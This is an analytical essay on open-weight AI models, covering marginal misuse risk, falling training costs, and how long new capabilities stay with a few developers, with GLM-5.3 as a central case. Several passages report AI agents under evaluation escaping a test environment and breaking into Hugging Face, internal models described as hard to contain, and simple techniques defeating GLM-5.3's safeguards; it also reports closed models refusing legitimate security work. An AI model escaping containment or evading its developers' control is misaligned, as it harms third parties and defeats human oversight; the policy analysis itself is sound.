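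The worry about power is still central to the case for open models. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, cites Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, who thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. Anthropic's experience in June gives this some support, because a single government department cut off users worldwide. Open weights let a university or a small country run a capable model without asking permission, although they do not remove the imbalance, since a frontier-sized cluster is still out of reach for most organisations.

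Advocates also argue that open weights allow outside scrutiny and lower prices. Some safety research requires access to the weights, such as studying what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, and AISI uses open models for part of its work. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from August 2026, compares two models on a broad index of useful tasks. GLM-5.3 scored 60 at $0.68 per task, while Claude Opus 5 scored 63 at $2.34. Such competition saves customers money even if they never download the weights.

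The most concrete evidence concerns defence. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open-weight models. Hugging Face wanted an AI model to help investigate. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the safeguards on American frontier models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes a similar case, in which Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused a software team's requests for security work. SaferAI recorded GLM-5.2's lack of refusals as a fault, but it made the model useful to Hugging Face.

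Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks people make too much of the episode. The Next Web reports his reply that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. Developers can also give defenders a capable model without giving it to everyone. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by the Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. This weakens the claim that defence needs open weights. But restricted access doesn't help defenders who aren't selected, and the company that selects them also sells the closed product.

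### Marginal risk and the case of GLM-5.3

By 2024 the argument over open models had become repetitive. One side would show that an open model could explain something dangerous, and the other would answer that a search engine could explain it too. To settle such exchanges, Kapoor, Bommasani, Narayanan and colleagues proposed in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* to judge an open model by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models and existing tools. Under their method, an analyst would name a specific threat, describe how much of it already exists and what defences there are, show what the open model adds, assess how easily defenders could adapt, and state the assumptions. Most of the earlier misuse studies they checked had skipped some of these steps. In their own examples, they judged that open language models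 then added little to the risk of automated searches for software flaws, while open image models had clearly made it easier to produce fake sexual pictures of real people.

GLM-5.3 is a good case for the test because its own developer hesitated to release the weights. On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced the model but said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks to finish security assessments and strengthen the safeguards. According to *GLM-5.3*, "cyber capability developed faster than we expected" as Z.ai scaled up the last stage of training. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said that to the best of his knowledge no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before (Baptista and Chen, Reuters). Z.ai still argued for openness, writing on X that a world with open attack surfaces "must also have an open shield". In the same post, Axios reported,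 it acknowledged that it could not control how people used or changed the model once the weights were public.

For an attacker who could already download Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 added different amounts to different skills. These are Z.ai's own measurements:

| Test | GLM-5.2 (June) | Kimi K3 (July) | GLM-5.3 (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding known flaws in code (CyberGym) | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% |
| Developing attacks on hardened software (ExploitBench) | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% |
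| Attack tasks completed in two hours, out of 869 (ExploitGym) | 29 | 36 | 105 |

The marginal risk is small for finding flaws and large for turning them into working attacks. This makes the 2024 finding a weaker guide to 2026, but the method behind it still holds, because it reveals the difference. The release also made the skill of turning flaws into attacks available with weak safeguards. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and that the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. They work for a competitor, but they also say that defenders will benefit from the model.

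Lambert replied that the predicted harm had not appeared. In an article of 6 October, summarised in *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), he wrote that more than a month after the model's release nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. This is evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but it is limited because a month is short and a victim can rarely tell which model an intruder used. The developer's logs might reveal this for a closed model, but there may be no logs for an open one. The loss of monitoring therefore also removes much of the evidence needed to measure marginal risk.

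The test has a further weakness when releases come in quick succession. Each new open model becomes part of what is "already available", the baseline for judging the next one. If each developer adds a little to the last release, every release can pass while attackers end up with far more than they had at the start. A regulator could avoid this by comparing each release with what was available on a fixed date, or with a fixed level of ability. The test also depends on how well closed models resist abuse. An open release adds less if criminals can jailbreak the weakest closed model, or reach a closed model through the same intermediaries that the distillers allegedly use.

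### Higher stakes for each decision

Horowitz and Kahn are right that copying undermines a nonproliferation regime for models. Nuclear suppliers can change their minds and stop shipping fuel, as the United States eventually did with the Indian reactor at Tarapur after India's bomb test in 1974. A developer that has published a model's weights can keep its next model closed, but people who have the published weights need nothing more from the developer to keep using them.

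The ease of copying also strengthens the few-sites claim. A single company or thief can give a capability to the whole world in an afternoon. Someone does have to send the file, whereas a virus copies itself (a model that spread by its own action would be a different problem). But sending the file can't be undone, so the only reliable time to prevent the harm is before the file is sent. The decision to train matters for a similar reason, because once weights exist they can be stolen, and they need guarding for as long as they are dangerous.

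GLM-5.3 shows that a developer may not know how much it is giving away when it releases a model's weights. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from further training. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, under a licence that Z.ai advertised as having "no regional limits" (quoted by SemiAnalysis). Another developer with enough chips and skill could have started from those weights and trained in the same direction. Tests before a release measure the model as it stands, but people who download it can train it further.

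Because so much depends on what happens before a model is released, it matters who has authority over the release. The Next Web reported in August that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models covered certain closed models and, so far, no open ones. The US government could make Anthropic switch off two models in June, but it had no comparable authority over Z.ai's release schedule, whereas the Chinese government did. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that Xi Jinping called in July for both openness and "security and controllability", and concludes that China has not yet decided how to balance them.

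## How quickly does a dangerous capability become cheap?

Even if every developer kept its weights private and nobody stole them, a dangerous capability would still spread, because other organisations could train their own models for less money each year. The cost of training a program to label photographs from the ImageNet collection with 93% accuracy fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses a simple formula to explain how a capability can reach more and more people while the biggest spenders stay ahead.

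### The access effect and the performance effect

The formula is

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money a developer spends on training compute. The function f_h turns this money into a number of computing operations, and f_a turns the operations into performance, p, such as how accurately a language model predicts text it has not seen. Both functions improve over time. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar bought on AI accelerators doubled about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the operations needed for 93% accuracy on ImageNet every nine months. These gains multiply. If a dollar buys twice as many operations and a task needs a third as many, the task costs a sixth of what it did.

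A developer who wants a fixed level of performance therefore pays less for it each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the *access effect*. A developer with a fixed budget gets better performance each year, which they call the *performance effect*. They illustrate both with an imaginary large developer, mid-sized company and individual, none of which can at first reach the performance needed for "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large developer reaches it first, then the company, then the individual. By the time the individual reaches it, the other two can do much more.

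The largest spender reaches a given capability first because more money buys more performance at any given date, and each improvement helps developers with large budgets as well as those with small ones. Pilz and colleagues initially assume that every developer spends a constant amount, benefits equally from improvements and can use only the models it trains itself. They also assume enough data and no ceiling on performance. They later relax all these assumptions.

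In practice, the leaders' budgets grow. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports in *Our latest work* that Anthropic's spending on compute is increasing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Leaders also keep their improvements secret. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023. Other developers have to wait for a leak, hire someone who knows the methods or rediscover them. Growing budgets and secrecy both make the leaders' advantage larger than the simple version of the formula implies.

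Published, stolen and distilled models have the opposite effect, because they let people skip some or all of the training cost. Latecomers can also catch up once performance nears a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer buys a meaningful lead. Some harms may have a ceiling too. Once a model can guide a novice through every step of a particular attack, a better model adds little to the danger.

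Specialised models are also an exception to the rule that large spenders reach a capability first. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 operations to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. A specialised tool for designing biological agents could be dangerous even if it was never expensive to train.

### From a billion dollars to a million

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer spends $1 billion on compute for the training run that first produces a dangerous capability. Suppose also that better algorithms then cut the compute required sixfold each year, and that the compute a dollar buys doubles every two years, a factor of about 1.4 a year. Together, these reduce the cost of producing the capability about 8.5-fold each year, to $118 million after one year, $14 million after two and $1.6 million after three. The cost reaches $1 million after a little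 over three years.

If algorithms improve only threefold a year, the cost falls about 4.2-fold a year and takes nearly five years to reach $1 million. Halving the rate of algorithmic improvement delays that point by only about a year and a half. At either rate, a developer that still spends $1 billion at the end of the period can train a model that would have cost $1 trillion at the start.

The $1 million covers only the compute for one successful run. The developer also needs data, skilled staff and money for failed experiments. Pilz and colleagues point out that training on a very large cluster is a difficult engineering problem, so access to compute does not guarantee a powerful model. Experiments may be a large part of the total. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026. That covered research, final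 training runs and serving customers. An imitator can avoid some of the failures, as the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment benefited from knowing that a bomb was possible. But the imitator still has to find out which methods worked.

The saving may also shrink as training runs get smaller. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought explains, using invented numbers, that many algorithmic improvements give little benefit in small runs and much more in large ones. Some of the methods that made a $1 billion run efficient might therefore hardly help a $1 million run, so the cost could fall more slowly towards the end than at the start.

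The cost of a capability also includes running the model. Training compute used to be a fair measure of a capability's cost, but reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, so part of their ability comes from compute that the user pays for each time. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on a benchmark, or standard test, has fallen about five- to tenfold a year, although much of the improvement in top scores came from models that cost more to run.

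Some attacks are already cheap to run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment in which researchers gave GLM-5.3, whose release Z.ai had delayed, security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. A criminal group could afford that and would not need to train a model.

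### How fast efficiency is improving

Early measurements showed slower progress than the example assumes. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving every 16 months. This was still faster than Moore's law, which would have given an 11-fold improvement in hardware over the same period.

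Estimates for language models are higher. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses annual improvements of threefold for algorithms and 1.3-fold for hardware. At those rates, the cost of a given capability would fall from $1 billion to $1 million in about five years. It concludes that to detect training to a given level of capability, inspectors must either monitor a great deal of compute from the start or steadily increase the amount they monitor.

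The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which combines the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. To estimate how much capability extra compute adds on its own, the paper compares models within families that share a training recipe but differ in compute. It attributes the remaining improvement at the frontier to better algorithms. It estimates that a developer whose training compute never grew would still gain about 0.3 units of capability a year, roughly half the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

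Ho and colleagues' estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to a 50-fold gain a year. Most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the effect of extra compute, for which they had only three families of four models each, all made by Meta. The Llama 2 family implies a fourfold yearly gain and the Llama 3.1 family a 20-fold one, and they do not know why the two differ so much. They also had too little data to test whether progress depends on the size of the training run, which is the problem Davidson describes.

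A still higher estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of capability with the least training compute, and finds that the compute needed fell 16- to 60-fold a year. This is a reasonable way to study proliferation, because an imitator would choose the cheapest method available. But a model trained with little compute may have been distilled from one trained with more, and its own training compute doesn't include what was used to train the original model. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models for this reason.

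The table applies these estimates to the billion-dollar example, with hardware value doubling every two years throughout.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Time from $1 billion to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | Low end for Ho and colleagues | 20 years |
| 3-fold | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 4.8 years |
| 6-fold | Central estimate of Ho and colleagues | 3.2 years |
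| 16-fold | Low end for MIRI | 2.2 years |
| 60-fold | High end for MIRI | 1.6 years |

Figures that Anthropic released in December 2026 make the top row hard to believe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, published data on the training of its models in response to an OpenAI proposal for pacing AI development, and he explains why in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new records. Pilz and colleagues note that GPT-4 was the first model to pass 10^25. Some of the best models of 2026 therefore used less than ten times that amount, although they were far more capable than GPT-4.

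backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, and noted that the figure includes the training that follows the initial text prediction. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. If the most dangerous capabilities appear only in those models, the figure is less alarming for monitors than it looks.

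IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic once described 10^26 operations as a starting point for rules on large developers, but has recommended 10^25 since June 2026. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets only about 15 months of progress.

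Kaplan's data also show why the cost of training a model from scratch can be a poor guide to the cost of a capability. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, the stage in which it practises tasks and a program rewards good results. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. In the formula, p barely changed while the models became more useful. A developer that downloads a good base model can pay for only the later stage, as Z.ai did when it turned the base of GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3.

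Progress on loss can also outpace progress in capability. Radar Digital cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than in the preceding years, without a matching acceleration in capabilities. A policymaker who wants to know how soon a particular attack will be cheap would learn more from testing cheap models on that attack than from either figure.

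In August 2025, Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI compared the best models that fit on one consumer gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, with the best models of any kind. According to the text preserved by Longterm Wiki, models running on a card costing under $2,500 could match the best models of six to twelve months earlier. The real delay may be somewhat longer, because small models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks. By late November 2026, Epoch had not updated this comparison, though it had published newer measurements of how far open models of any size trail closed ones. The largest open models, such as Kimi K3, are far too big for a gaming card.

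### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Whether a policy still works as costs fall depends on what it is meant to control. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A frontier target covers the most capable models at any given time, for example because a government wants to know how quickly AI is advancing. A fixed-capability target covers one level of ability, such as being able to help a novice engineer smallpox or hack the American power grid. That level stays the same as the frontier advances, and more people can afford to reach it every year.

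*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes to keep dangerous models from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding weights and building in safeguards. In reply, Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former OpenAI board member, asks readers to imagine that advances in nuclear technology keep reducing the amount of uranium and the level of enrichment needed for a small nuclear weapon. At first, governments could watch large uranium stocks and advanced enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would intrude on more people each year while catching fewer of the dangerous ones.

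The uranium analogy illustrates the access effect well, but it understates how easily AI capabilities can spread. A person who extracted uranium from a field would have enough for one bomb, and the next person would have to extract more. If just one of the many developers who can afford to train an AI model publishes its weights, others can use it without training their own. A nonproliferation policy would therefore fail long before everyone could afford training.

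Both sides in the argument over chips can be right, because restricting a fixed capability is different from restricting the frontier. Toner thinks export controls are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting how many organisations can build the clusters that frontier models require. Similarly, a regulator who uses a compute threshold to cover a fixed capability has to lower it every year, until it reaches universities and small companies. Covering the frontier only requires keeping up with a few leading developers, though this is still harder than it sounds, since Anthropic's figures show that outsiders had overestimated how much compute some frontier models take.

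Toner says her argument covers misuse but not loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators and they cannot reliably stop it. Pilz and colleagues give a reason to think that falling costs matter there too. If the leading developers recognised that a kind of model was uncontrollable and refused to build it, the number of other developers able to build it would keep growing through the access effect. The leaders' restraint would work for a time, but after that, preventing anyone from building such a model would involve all the difficulties Toner describes with trying to block a fixed capability.

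### What happened to the cost of a bomb

Officials once expected nuclear weapons to get cheaper as well. In the secret study of 1963, Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, told President Kennedy that many more countries might go nuclear after 1973 because the cost of acquiring weapons "may come down by a factor of two to five times" (Asterisk). This was a forecast for roughly a decade, and nobody seems to have measured how the cost actually changed. A training run becomes two to five times cheaper in four to nine months at the rates in the billion-dollar example, with sixfold gains from algorithms.

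Nuclear technology improved when centrifuge plants, which use less power and are easier to hide, replaced the enormous diffusion plants in which the United States first enriched most of its uranium. But a bomb still required kilograms of fissile material. Robichaud adds that after 1974, governments made building a bomb more expensive, slower and riskier through export controls and inspections. A state that began a weapons programme in 1990 could draw on decades of published physics, but it faced obstacles that India had not faced in the early 1970s.

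Governments can also make AI training more expensive by restricting chips, but they would have to raise costs more than eightfold every year to cancel the fall in the example. Exporters of nuclear equipment never faced a comparable fall in costs. A restriction that made chips five times as expensive for a particular group would delay it by about nine months, after which the same training run would cost the group what it did before the restriction. Whether that delay is worthwhile depends on what defenders can do in that time.

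## How long does a new capability stay with a few developers?

Falling costs spread a capability only after somebody has produced it. Defenders of the nuclear comparison reply that a new capability first appears in very few places, because only a handful of companies can build the best models. While only those companies have the capability, the few-sites claim describes AI well. Since 2025, several groups have estimated how long this period lasts by measuring the capability lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its first appearance in an open-weight one.

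The lag measures how long people outside the companies that build closed models wait before they can have comparable weights themselves. One company often has a capability to itself for less time than that, because competitors with closed models catch up first. In April 2026, Meta's closed model Muse Spark scored 155 on Epoch AI's general index, the same as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the same month as Muse Spark, scored 152.

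### General ability

Epoch AI's index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that open models had trailed the best models by an average of three months since January 2023. The gap was about seven points on the index, roughly the difference between OpenAI's o3 and its successor, GPT-5. In May 2026, Epoch AI found a four-month lag and an eight-point gap for the first five months of that year.

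For each day of the period, Epoch took the best open model then available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. This test was lenient, because the open model counted as level with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of samples. Epoch produced these samples by repeatedly resampling the benchmark scores and recalculating the index each time. If Epoch had required the open model's actual score to be higher, the average lag would have been six months.

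Kimi K2.6 shows how much the rule matters. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Ignoring uncertainty, these scores put K2.6 about five months behind when it came out. But each score is uncertain by several points, so K2.6 could plausibly have been as good as Gemini 3 Pro, and Epoch's rule treats it as if it were.

The eight-point gap also suggests a lag longer than four months. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. At that pace, eight points is nearly seven months of progress. Defenders should use the four-month figure to estimate the earliest date at which criminals might have today's best capabilities. The longer figure is better for estimating when open models will clearly have them.

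*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine-learning author Raschka (2026), applies a simpler rule to a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears, so by 3 December it was 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December.

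Raschka's figures for earlier releases don't show a steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in the summer of 2026.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and measures how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. It finds that this time has halved with every era. Open models needed 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six.

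Three eras are too few to establish a law, and the result depends on which model counts as the first of an era. The last catch-up time is close to half of 8.5 months if measured from Opus 4.5, but about 70% if measured from GPT-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the leading models is subjective.

### Hacking skill

General indexes may be a poor guide to dangerous abilities, so two governments have tested hacking separately. AISI, the British institute, used 70 narrow tasks in areas such as cryptography and reverse engineering. The easiest suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, while the eight hardest require at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the best models of February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was about five months behind.

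On the simulated 32-step break-in to a company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the overall lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten in its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025. It gave the network results less weight because it had few such networks. It also could not tell whether a model stopped because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long plan. That distinction would matter little to a hospital that needs to know when criminals could automate a whole attack.

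The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) uses a method from school testing called item response theory. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model succeeds is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI fits all the abilities and difficulties together, which puts models on one scale even if they were not all tested on the same tasks. Its overall scale uses 15 benchmarks and 35 models. On that scale, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On a separate scale for hacking, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI had also found a four-month gap on its narrow tasks, and this agreement makes the figure more credible than either result alone.

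In October 2026 Epoch published a version of its index that measures hacking ability. GLM-5.3 scored 160, above GPT-5.4 from March (157) but below GPT-5.5 (162) and Claude Mythos Preview (165), both from April. Barry puts the lag at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Part of that lag is waiting time, because GLM-5.3's weights had already been public for about seven weeks when the index came out. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that some of the scores come from only a few tests, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had both reached 171 by October.

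AISI had warned in July that it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. One nearly did on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws into working attacks. CAISI measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview and 21.4% for GLM-5.2, and in August Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3. The comparison is inexact because Z.ai's own score for GLM-5.2 was three points higher than CAISI's, but the gap still shrank from 36 points to a few in under five months. Fasano and colleagues, who have access to the closed Mythos Preview, also judged in September that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the kind that Mythos Preview had introduced five months earlier.

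### Why the measurements differ

Another way to measure the lag is to count the time between a closed model first passing a given benchmark score and an open model passing the same score. For example, o1-preview passed several such scores in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 passed them 4.3 months later. Across 17 benchmarks, this method gives a 2026 lag of four to six months where the questions are public and eight to ten months where they are private. For both kinds of benchmark, the lag was shortest around R1's release in January 2025 and has grown since, whereas AISI found the opposite trend for hacking.

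| Test | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general index | May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Nine public benchmarks | 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 2026 | 8–10 months |
| AISI, narrow hacking tasks | July 2026 | 4–5 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | July 2026 | about 7 months |
| CAISI, overall | July 2026 | 6 months |
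| CAISI, hacking | July 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry, hacking index | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, general index | December 2026 | 3 months |

The difference between scores on public and private questions probably comes from tuning. A developer can practise on public questions, or on close imitations, and raise its model's score without improving the model much at anything else. For example, the American assessment of GLM-5.2 used PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model must rewrite a program in a different programming language. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding as somewhere between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but it passed only 41.7% of the hidden checks, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 78.0% for GPT-5.5. According to CAISI, it was significantly worse than even the older Opus 4.6. On a public set of graduate science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Opus 4.8 scored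 90.9%.

Near-ties of this sort can also arise, even without tuning, because many public tests have become too easy. When every model scores above 95%, as on CAISI's mathematics tests, the scores cannot show much of a gap. Newer or more unusual tests can still reveal one. For example, Epoch AI asked models to reason about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture, which few developers are likely to have trained their models to do, and found open models about seven months behind.

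Other errors make open models look worse than they are. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, where faulty settings can lower a model's scores. AISI did not use special prompts or tools to improve the open models' performance, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. An attacker with a specific target would have more reason than AISI to make that effort.

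The gap between open and closed models tends to be larger on long tasks than on short ones. Epoch gave six models eleven jobs from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting research articles, with one attempt each and no help. Mantell and Stewart report that closed models did best on well-defined jobs such as coding, while open models struggled even with those. Cloutier and colleagues similarly prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, although Kimi K3 may score higher on their own tests. They prefer Fable partly because the product around it is better and partly because benchmarks don't fully capture real work.

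Four to seven months is a reasonable estimate of the lag for hacking, and it is probably longer for lengthy or unfamiliar tasks. Three months is best read as a lower limit, because one three-month figure comes from a lenient rule and the other from a very recent open release.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these measurements start when a closed model becomes available to testers, but its developer has had it for longer. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later. They assume, for the sake of argument, that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, in which case it would have waited 114 days before releasing Fable 5 to the public. Raschka's 175 days for Amazon's Ergo start from that release. Adding the 114 days gives 289 days, or more than nine months, between the end of training at Anthropic and the arrival of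 an open American model with a similar score.

That sum measures how long the capability was out of the public's reach, but it exaggerates Anthropic's lead over Amazon, which must also have had its model for some time before publishing the weights. Comparing release dates can also mislead, because safety testing delays some companies more than others. If Anthropic and OpenAI spend longer on tests than Moonshot or Z.ai do, the lag between releases will be shorter than the lag between the developers' abilities. Cloutier and colleagues accept that this could happen, but point out that long delays before release are nothing new.

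Some models are never released. Epoch AI leaves any model without enough public test results out of its index, and warns that leading companies sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety or business reasons. Its May 2026 data include an unreleased mathematical research system from Google DeepMind, which has no score. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. If so, the gap between the best existing model and the best open one is larger than any figure in the table, and outsiders cannot measure how much larger.

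### Who owns the largest clusters

AI computing hardware is also concentrated. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking of data centres put SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Tennessee, first among those in operation, with an estimated 946 megawatts for its computing equipment. That is nearly forty times the power of the 20,000-chip Amazon cluster that counted as large in early 2024.

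China's biggest data centers have much less computing capacity than Colossus 2. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in the country, had about 7% as much. The obstacle is chips rather than electricity, which China has plenty of. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones do less work for the same power.

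Owning the largest site does not guarantee the best model. According to Mantell and Stewart, the top five models on the general index in October 2026 were Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra with 169 points, GPT-6.1 Sol with 168, and Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 with 166. None came from SpaceX. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within three points of one another, which is less than three months of progress at the recent pace. The few leading developers that month were therefore three American companies.

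A small site can still be dangerous, as a rough calculation shows. Amazon's 2024 cluster used about 1.25 kilowatts per H100 chip, so 946 megawatts would power about 750,000 chips. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 750,000 chips would complete 10^26 operations in about four days, and a site with 7% of the capacity would take about eight weeks. Newer chips would be faster. Most of the Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so a site like Horinger could in principle complete the final training run for such a model.

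The smaller site could not run as many experiments beforehand or serve as many customers afterwards, and the extra experiments help the owners of large clusters reach a capability first. But the calculation makes it less surprising that Chinese open models trail by months, when a fourteenfold difference between the largest sites might suggest years. It also means that an inspector who visited only the giant sites could miss a dangerous training run, especially one that used methods the leaders had already worked out.

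### Misuse and hazards at the frontier

Whether a lag of a few months matters depends on the hazard. A policy against misuse usually concerns a fixed capability, such as building a working attack on a web browser without expert help. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August. Between those dates, a government trying to keep that level of skill from criminals could have focused on a few American companies. After August, restrictions on those companies could no longer achieve this. For misuse, concentration is therefore temporary, and each open release makes the nuclear comparison less accurate.

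Nathan Lambert doubts that even the temporary concentration did much good in this case. He wrote in early October that if Mythos had leaked in April, attacks would have increased sooner but the world would have been "more or less fine". Later that month, a wave of critical flaws in widely used software became known as "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view, though he admits he is nervous and wonders whether "fine" was the right word. The wave is hard to interpret, because defenders also use AI to find flaws, and a published flaw is not the same as an attack. But if an earlier leak would only have brought the same trouble forward by a few months, the lag delayed that trouble, and the value of the delay depends on what defenders did with the time.

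Other hazards arise before release, while a developer is training the newest model, testing it or using it for its own work. In July 2026, for example, agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still evaluating them, so it made no difference how many businesses had adopted AI or whether anyone could download the weights. Only OpenAI could have prevented the agents' escape by securing its test environment. This resembles an accident at a reactor or a containment laboratory, where safety depends on the people who run the site.

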